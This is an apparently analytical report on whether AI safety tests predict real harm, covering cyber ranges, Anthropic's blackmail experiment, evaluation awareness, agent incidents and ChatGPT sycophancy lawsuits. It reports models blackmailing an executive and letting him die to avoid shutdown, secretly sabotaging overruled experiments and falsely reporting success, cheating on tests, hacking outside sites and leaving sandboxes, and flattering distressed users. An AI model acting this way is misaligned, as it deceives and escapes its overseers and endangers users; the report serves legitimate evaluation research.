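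Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Programs such as ARTEX helped attackers because they worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described a broader shift towards "largely automated" cyberattacks.

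### Whether the tests came first

The order of events differs from one kind of attack to another:

| Kind of attack | First published result on AISI's ranges | Documented cases in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does most of the work and people make key decisions | Not tested | Campaign disclosed in November 2025 |
| AI attacks weakly defended systems with little help | April 2026 | ARTEX attacks from August 2026 |
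| AI finds its own way through a hardened network | December 2026 | No clear public case |

For weakly defended systems, the range result came about four months before the wave of attacks, but its success as a forecast was partly luck. AISI had tested one of the most capable models in the world, which few people could use, while the attackers mostly used cheap models with a free program that did not exist in April. The range correctly showed what kind of target was becoming vulnerable, but it could not have shown who would attack, with which model, or when.

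Tests of leading models may still give early warning of what cheaper models will do. In AISI's 2025 cyber evaluations, open-weight models trailed leading models by six to ten months, and the institute later found that the gap had narrowed. It cautions that these findings do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability.

The lack of a public case like Zero Energy is weak evidence that such attacks won't happen. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only in November, and successful intruders have good reason to stay hidden.

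Field records can also lag behind events. In late September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) said that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) said much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC said its "marked rise" had begun in September. The earlier statements may have concerned all attacks and the later one only those using AI, or officials may have needed time to recognise the pattern. Either way, anyone comparing range results with the public record in early November could have concluded that the tests were a false alarm.

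### From capability to number of attacks

A range measures how likely an attempt is to succeed under certain conditions. The number of intrusions also depends on how many attempts attackers make.

Suppose attackers use an excellent model against ten networks and succeed every time, while others use a cheap model against 100,000 networks and succeed 1% of the time. The cheap model causes 1,000 intrusions and the excellent one causes ten, although the excellent model would appear far more dangerous in tests on any cyber range.

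The number of attempted intrusions depends on motive and access. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally. The same groups can therefore try more targets. Access depends on price, safeguards, and whether the developer releases the model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity work than the version AISI tested, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access.

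Defence affects both an attack's chance of success and the damage it does, and defenders can react to a test result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme costing over $100 million to secure important software. If such efforts work, few attacks will follow even when a test has correctly measured a dangerous ability, so a low count of later attacks would not prove the test wrong.

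### Too alarming, or not alarming enough

Ranges may well overstate the risk. No security team was watching Zero Energy, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. This matters because the NCSC says that current attack programs are easy to detect. A team that noticed an intruder in the first hour would have about 14 hours left to stop a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. AISI accepts that its test does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network.

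There is also good reason to think that ranges understate what attackers could do with these models. AISI describes its own results as a lower bound. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's computing limit, and AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. Zorz reports that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Attackers can have all three. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and that combination of human and model mattered in the 2025 campaign.

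Which error is larger probably depends on the target. Many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so a range without defenders is realistic for them. Range results are most worrying for these organisations, and the ARTEX attacks support this. For a company with an alert security team, a perfect score on Zero Energy is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a real attack, and no public record yet supplies the missing evidence.

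Testers could narrow that uncertainty without hiring a security team for every run. For each attempt, they could record when the model first set off an alarm that a competent defender would have investigated, and report how far it had got by then. A model that took control of the network before the first alarm would be dangerous to nearly everybody, while one that set off dozens of alarms in its first ten minutes would mainly threaten unmonitored networks.

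## The blackmail test and the conduct of deployed agents

On a cyber range, testers tell an agent to attack so they can measure its capability, or what it is able to do. Other tests measure propensity, or what a model tends to do, by looking for harm that nobody asked for, such as an agent deceiving or threatening the people it works for. Propensity is harder to test because the testers have to give the model a chance to misbehave without telling it to, and any detail they invent may make misbehavior more or less likely.

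### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The best-known test of this kind is an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers invented a company, Summit Bridge, and put a model in charge of monitoring its email. The model could read every message and send its own without approval. The messages revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. VentureBeat quotes a message from one run in which Claude threatened to send details of the affair to his wife and the board unless he cancelled the shutdown.

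The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat and the programmer Simon Willison give the results for some of them, each based on 100 runs:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In this version, the model had a goal that its replacement would not share. Some models still blackmailed Johnson when the replacement had the same goal. The researchers also tested a conflict over goals with no threat of replacement, in a scenario about a military contractor, and all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37% in one comparison.

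In the most extreme version, Johnson was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could prevent its replacement by cancelling the automatic call to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs, where it had no reason to let Johnson die. Opus 4 had blackmailed more often than DeepSeek-R1 but cancelled the call less often, so even within one experiment, which model looked worse depended on the scenario.

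The researchers said at the time that they knew of no such case in real use of any company's models. One of them, Aengus Lynch, told VentureBeat that permission barriers mostly prevent deployed systems from taking actions like these. The simulated company also had no person or software checking what the model sent.

### A story that invites its ending

Fortune (2025) reports the researchers' view that such consistent results across developers are a sign of "a more fundamental risk" rather than one company's quirk. But the researchers also gave every model the same scenario. If a scenario pushes hard enough towards blackmail, most models will produce it, so the similar rates may be due more to the scenario than to the models.

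The researchers say they deliberately left the models no way to achieve their goals other than blackmail, and that models preferred ethical options when they had any. The researchers also placed the important facts right next to each other, which they warn may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act has to go off later. A model that has learned from a lot of fiction may treat an affair and a deadline in the same inbox as things it is meant to use.

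Real inboxes are much messier than the one in the blackmail test. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare two versions of one situation. In the tidy version, a model is told that its replacement arrives tomorrow and that it has an opportunity to copy itself, then asked whether it will. In the realistic version, the news comes in a cheerful email about a software update, among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy. Nobody points out that the update concerns the agent or that it could do anything about it. The paper mainly criticizes tests that ask a model what it would do. The blackmail experiment is better because the model has to send the email itself, but its clues are closer to those in the tidy version.

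Anthropic later found evidence that the story affected the model's behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by acting as an AI in such a story would. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when they gave the AI a name other than "Claude". Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehaviour, even though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

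*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes the broadest criticism, comparing research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace had hoped to converse with his own chimpanzee, Nim, but one of Nim's "sentences" consisted of 16 signs begging for an orange. When Terrace went through recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

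Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the people who write AI scenarios may be prompting models in a similar way, and that a menacing cover story makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it then learns that another is better, and nobody would worry. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down may waver for the same reason, but researchers could report this as resistance to shutdown. Running both versions would show how much of the result depends on the menacing story. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the blackmail study shows models can resort to blackmail but reveals little about how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

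They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not predict behaviour off stage. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, unlike an actor on stage, an agent with access to email sends a real threat even if it is "playing a part". If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, one would expect similar misconduct in deployment on the rare occasions when real events resemble the start of a thriller.

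### Why nobody has staged it better

Studies across the field share this weakness. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behaviour such as deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, and found that none had high external validity. Three of the researchers scored each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote.

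They rated the blackmail study "proceed with caution" on external validity and said that it made deception and self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence but it has serious limits, not that the behaviour is improbable. They note that harm was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving instead of a drive for self-preservation.

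The ratings are judgements, and the studies cover models only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. The lack of strong evidence is more informative as a result, because this selection should have made strong evidence more likely to appear.

Defenders of these tests can reply, as Mook did for psychology, that an artificial experiment is a good way to show that something can happen. The blackmail experiment showed that a leading model can resort to blackmail despite its safety training. Before June 2025, somebody could reasonably have believed that safety training would prevent this under any circumstances.

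Uuk and colleagues add that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous behaviour both realistically and responsibly. A fully realistic version of the server-room scenario would need a real person in danger and an agent able to stop the rescue. Low external validity may therefore reflect ethical limits on research, and it is not evidence that the risk is low.

This is a good defence of running such tests, but 96% is still not an estimate of anything outside Summit Bridge. The defence also applies only to the most serious cases. Testers don't have to endanger a life to find out whether an agent cheats on a programming task or uses a password without permission. They can stage those situations realistically, and developers can look for them in their own logs.

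### When the score fell to zero

Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. The meaning of that score depends on how each model achieved it.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the test, with replies in which the model did not misbehave. This reduced the average rate of misconduct on the blackmail test and two similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced the same improvement.

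Training on near-copies of the test lowered the score without reducing misconduct on separate automated audits. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail score was a poor guide to its general conduct, because in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the near-copies. Later models did not have this training either, so their scores are more informative, though their training data may include accounts of the original blackmail experiment. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem in their own experiments by using models whose initial training predated the original experiment's publication.

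Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Using the tool Petri, an AI auditor ran models from six developers through new simulated jobs. In one job, the model is a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company, and the project leader has overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. In one of the 11, it reported that the experiment had completed successfully and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly.

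Lynch and colleagues ran 11 other models through this scenario. Only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once, but many models overrode the decision openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11. Both came after Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic says its models since then have had perfect scores on the older blackmail test. A model can evidently stop blackmailing people and still make decisions that belong to someone else.

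Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a version that made it fail. Also, 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

Another of their scenarios shows that one transcript can establish little. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing a company and has paid himself $35,000 that investors don't know about. In one run, the agent sent the investors misleading notices and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to falsify board minutes. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, then passed information to a lawyer and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. Depending on which run they read, someone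 could take GPT-5.5 for an accomplice, an honest employee or a whistleblower.

### Being able to recognise a test

Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test. They accept that this is far from enough to rule out evaluation awareness, partly because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Evaluation awareness can also mean that a model is able to identify a test when asked, that it raises the possibility unprompted, or that it behaves differently because it recognises the test.

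Williams and colleagues measured the first two of these for GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, the replayed conversations they used for forecasting, and conventional tests. They showed each finished transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

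| Transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| Tests of coding, maths and research ability | 98.9–100% | 0% |

The model can tell conventional tests from real conversations almost perfectly. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named as a solution. When the model mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often doing homework or trying out what the model could do.

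However, a test can be recognisable without influencing the model. The reward-hacking tests were recognisable every time, but the model mentioned an alignment test in only about one run in 80. In a related objection to earlier research of this kind, Summerfield and colleagues say that sorting other people's transcripts doesn't show that a model knows about its own situation, just as a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its computer is indoors.

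That objection is fair, but it applies less to the reasoning data, where the model is writing about its current task. Williams and colleagues also counted a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model's work. It occurred in 76% of the reward-hacking runs and 62% of the scheming runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. So a model may reason a lot about the grader without concluding that it is in an alignment test.

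### Acting on the suspicion

Anthropic's 2025 experiment provides the most quoted evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

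This suggests that a test can make a model look much better behaved than it would be elsewhere. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in a run could have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail. Both rates are also well below the 96% in the main experiment, perhaps because asking the question made the model more careful or because another part of the set-up had changed. Nor is 55.1% an estimate of blackmail in deployment, because a model's belief that Summit Bridge is real doesn't make the scenario more realistic.

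There is stronger evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behavior. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on its own o3 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For o3, statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment" had a causal effect on how often the model misbehaved.

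The effect can go in either direction. OpenAI compared a version of o3 from before its safety training with the released model. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct (here, deliberately scoring badly) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed secret sabotage about as often when it said it suspected a test (7 of 12 runs) as when it did not (4 of 8). A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by multiplying every failure rate by a fixed number.

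Even the good result on the log test is ambiguous, because OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Training can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. As o3 learned to solve difficult problems, the share of alignment-test runs in which it explicitly mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training tasks included no alignment tests. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, some of o3's later alignment training at least doubled this awareness.

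Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem, because GPT-5.2 was no more likely to take them for tests than it was real conversations. But they give agents few opportunities for serious misconduct, and models voice suspicion most often in the scenarios that do offer them.

### An agent that attacked a critic

In February 2026, about eight months after Anthropic's researchers had said they knew of no real case of agentic misalignment, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The maintainer had rejected code that the agent submitted. The agent was running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permission to use a person's tools and accounts. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing his decision, and call it a "real-world warning sign".

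The case's most important similarity to the blackmail test is that the agent used someone's reputation to pressure them when they blocked its goal. But nobody was about to shut this agent down, and it had harmless alternatives, such as improving the code or working on something else. In those respects the case is more worrying than the experiment, where the researchers had removed every other option.

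The incident differs from the blackmail test in other respects. The agent published its complaints openly instead of threatening to reveal a secret, and a rejected contribution is far less serious than a death in a server room. How much the incident reveals about the model also depends on the instructions the agent's owner gave it. If the owner told it to fight for its work by any means, its fault would be following instructions badly rather than developing a hostile plan of its own.

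The case does not show how common such coercion is. Many people run such agents, and researchers do not observe most of these agents. An attack on a well-known project is also much more likely to attract attention than a rude email to a shopkeeper.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

The largest known collection of agent misconduct is not public. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In some of these incidents, agents bypassed restrictions, left their test environments or hijacked websites. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

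This number can't be compared with a failure rate from a test because it combines internal testing with real use, and successful attempts with failed ones. Some of the incidents came from exercises much like red-teaming, in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low rate can produce a large total. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial experiment where it could not solve the task any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts from testing alone.

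The individual cases are more informative. In the one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe, hundreds of agents coordinated and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity test. Other OpenAI agents breached an Australian government website, tried to hack US government sites, and leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

None of these incidents closely resembles the events at Summit Bridge. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were cheating on a test, and the harm was serious because they had the skill and access to reach a real company. On the government websites, agents seem to have exceeded their permissions, and the leak of images appears to be a failure to protect private data. Nothing in Mills's account suggests that any of these agents was trying to avoid replacement or had a grudge against a person. Investigators may still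 find such motives, since many of the incidents remain unpublished.

The Hugging Face case also has features of both a test and deployment, because it happened during a test of an unreleased model but had a real victim. Some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off caused by unusual testing conditions, and security researchers told Axios that simple fixes would prevent parts of it. Other researchers and executives doubted that companies could anticipate every route an agent might take. Both views may be right, because fixing one route doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, which was a better score.

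### Testing for ordinary cheating

If most misconduct in the field consists of cheating and overstepping, tests of ordinary tasks should be a better guide to it than elaborate stories about blackmail. Gray Swan's test is of this kind. It had covered 20 models by December 2026, and four that came out in November scored as follows:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
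| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for a developer to lower the score by training on near-copies, as Anthropic did with the blackmail test. The gap between Astra and Hydrogen is large enough that it would probably remain if the setting changed somewhat, but the one between Astra and Sol is too small to mean much.

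The percentages are harder to interpret as rates. Each is an average over 25 equally weighted scenarios, regardless of how common each kind of task is in real work. An average of 8% could come from a model that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a company whose work resembles those two scenarios would see much more cheating than one whose work doesn't. Evaluation awareness is a further problem. GPT-5.2 often reasoned about its grader in OpenAI's tests for the same kind of cheating, and a newer model could have a low score partly because it expects somebody to check.

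Finding out would require comparing these scores with rates from real work, and hardly any such rates exist for agents. OpenAI's rates for lying about tools come from ChatGPT, and its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed coding tasks gave only a relative change. So nobody outside the companies can tell whether a score of 0.8% on Gray Swan's test corresponds to one real task in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

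## ChatGPT's flattery and users in distress: harms that pre-release tests missed

Evidence from deployment is better for chatbots than for agents, and OpenAI has explained one chatbot failure in unusual detail. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

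### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the models so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

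OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had appeared a few days earlier and was much shorter. It said the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The updated model had gone through several kinds of check before its release:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
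| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | No reported warning |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests that informed release decisions measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh a few testers' unfavorable impressions of an update against good test scores and satisfied trial users. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

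The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and feedback. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Simon Willison (2025) reported that several journalists who wanted to write about the fault had contacted him by 30 April. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model had endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

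### A realistic trial with the wrong measure

The main problem was how OpenAI judged the A/B test, not unrealistic prompts. People in the test used the model for their own purposes, which is more realistic than any invented prompt. But OpenAI relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and flattery can improve all of these. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings in training, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to win approval.

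It is less clear what went wrong in the automated tests. OpenAI says they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, which could mean that the prompts gave the model little chance to flatter or that the graders ignored flattery. The company could find out by grading both versions' replies to the old prompts for sycophancy. If the April version did clearly worse, the prompts were good enough and only the grading was at fault.

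The expert testers' unease was the only warning, and OpenAI gave it too little weight. This is easier to see in hindsight, since testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI does not say how often that happens. Still, a person using the model freely can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI could have delayed the release while the testers collected examples of what felt wrong and somebody measured how common it was. Instead, after its tests missed the sycophancy, OpenAI discounted the testers' concerns and released the update. It has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let such problems block a release even when other results look good.

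The flattery came to light within days of deployment, which supports OpenAI's more recent view that developers should pair tests with limited, monitored use. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. But the A/B test was itself a form of limited use, and it missed the problem. The flattery was discovered quickly after wider release because it was common and easy to notice. A harm that affects one user in a thousand, in private and over several months, would be much harder to detect.

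### Conversations that go wrong slowly

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The same day, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. A tester who sends one alarming message and reads one reply would miss this weakening.

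Risk can also build up across separate conversations. A user might express suicidal intent in one chat and ask a related but harmless-looking question in another. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make the model respond appropriately in the second chat.

The same words can also be harmless from one person and a warning sign from another. In OpenAI's example, a user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive all day and night. ChatGPT might take this as playful and encourage it, which would be dangerous if the user were in a manic episode. An invented prompt has no real person behind it, so the tester has to decide what it means and may make the danger more obvious than it would be in a real conversation.

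*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

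Moore and colleagues confirmed only 69 user messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, or about one in 3,100. Even in the logs of people who came to harm, a grader looking only for explicit signs of crisis would flag almost none of the messages. Much of what worried them was in chatbot replies that would look merely odd or overenthusiastic if read individually, such as a declaration of affection or extravagant praise for an idea.

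The study does not show what caused the harm. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest, but people already attached to the chatbot might both write such messages and keep talking. The researchers also had no comparison group of heavy users who were not harmed. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed only moderately with human readers, though about as much as the readers agreed with one another.

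### The lawsuits

According to PPC Land's account of the Raine family's complaint, Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT moved over seven months from schoolwork to mental distress. By then, according to the complaint, ChatGPT had become a "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The family also alleges that Sam Altman brought forward GPT-4o's 2024 release to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

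The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or directed Adam to human help. If so, the product failed to act on danger that its software had detected, and a test that only grades the model's replies would not reveal that failure.

In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits in California (*Order Re*, 2026). In their petition, the plaintiffs blame psychological dependency on several features of ChatGPT, including its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability. Most of these features would have little effect in a single exchange, and a test prompt sent on its own doesn't test memory at all.

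By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT introduced increasingly dark ideas after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. Few red-teamers would think to start a test that way. The family also says that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he later expressed suicidal thoughts.

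In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. In the California cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

These are one side's allegations, and the courts have not yet ruled on them. Even if they are accurate, no one can tell from chat logs what would have happened to a troubled person without the chatbot. The increase from 12 suits to 33 doesn't reliably show whether the harm is becoming more common, because publicity and specialist law firms can bring older cases to court. The cases are most useful to testers as detailed examples of how a conversation can become dangerous.

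### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The ethicist Raicu notes that Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The percentages would then amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, though some people may belong to both groups. These estimates cover users who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

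The company warned that its estimates could change considerably, because such conversations are rare enough for false alarms to distort the count.

OpenAI also compared its August version of GPT-5 with an update released on 3 October, using more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each of three areas. It separately estimated how far bad replies had fallen in production traffic. The test scores are shares of acceptable replies, so the table converts them to failures:

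| Area | Test failures, before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

Failures fell in all three areas, both on the test and in production, and the two reductions were almost the same for suicide and self-harm. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the test but only by about two thirds in production. Applying the test's reduction to real use would therefore predict about a third as many remaining failures as OpenAI estimated.

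The most likely reason is how OpenAI chose the test conversations. As with Challenging Prompts, it built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Developers can make rapid progress on known failures while real users continue to run into others. A test made from an old model's failures also tends to overstate its successor's improvement, because some of those failures happened by chance and would not recur even if the model hadn't changed.

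OpenAI used the same written definitions of good and bad replies to teach the model and to measure it. This could make the improvement look too large in both the test and the production estimate, so it does not explain the gap between them. OpenAI had also added crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. These changes might have narrowed the gap, because they could improve replies in production without affecting a test of the model alone. They may be why the improvement on suicide and self-harm was no smaller in production than in the test.

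Clinicians found a smaller improvement. They compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and judged that it gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and other severe conditions, 52% fewer about suicide, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further cut of 65% would make the total reduction about 74%, nearly twice the 39% that clinicians found for psychosis and other severe conditions.

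The figures don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different conversations and graders. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, and random disagreement makes real differences between models look smaller. But the clinicians were the best qualified to judge the replies, so their smaller figures are a reason to be cautious about the larger ones.

OpenAI published the percentage by which the failure rate in production had fallen, but not the rate itself. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20 bad replies in 100 to seven, or from 20 in 1,000 to seven. If one in 20 of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania still received a bad reply each week, 28,000 people would be affected.

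The agreement on direction is modest evidence that the difficult conversations can predict behavior in production. There were only three comparisons, all for one update that OpenAI had designed to fix these problems. A stronger test would use an update made for some other purpose, like the one in April 2025, and check whether the score predicted an unintended change. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirmed that it had added tests of mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release checks. But Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much a good score means.

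### Longer tests in 2026

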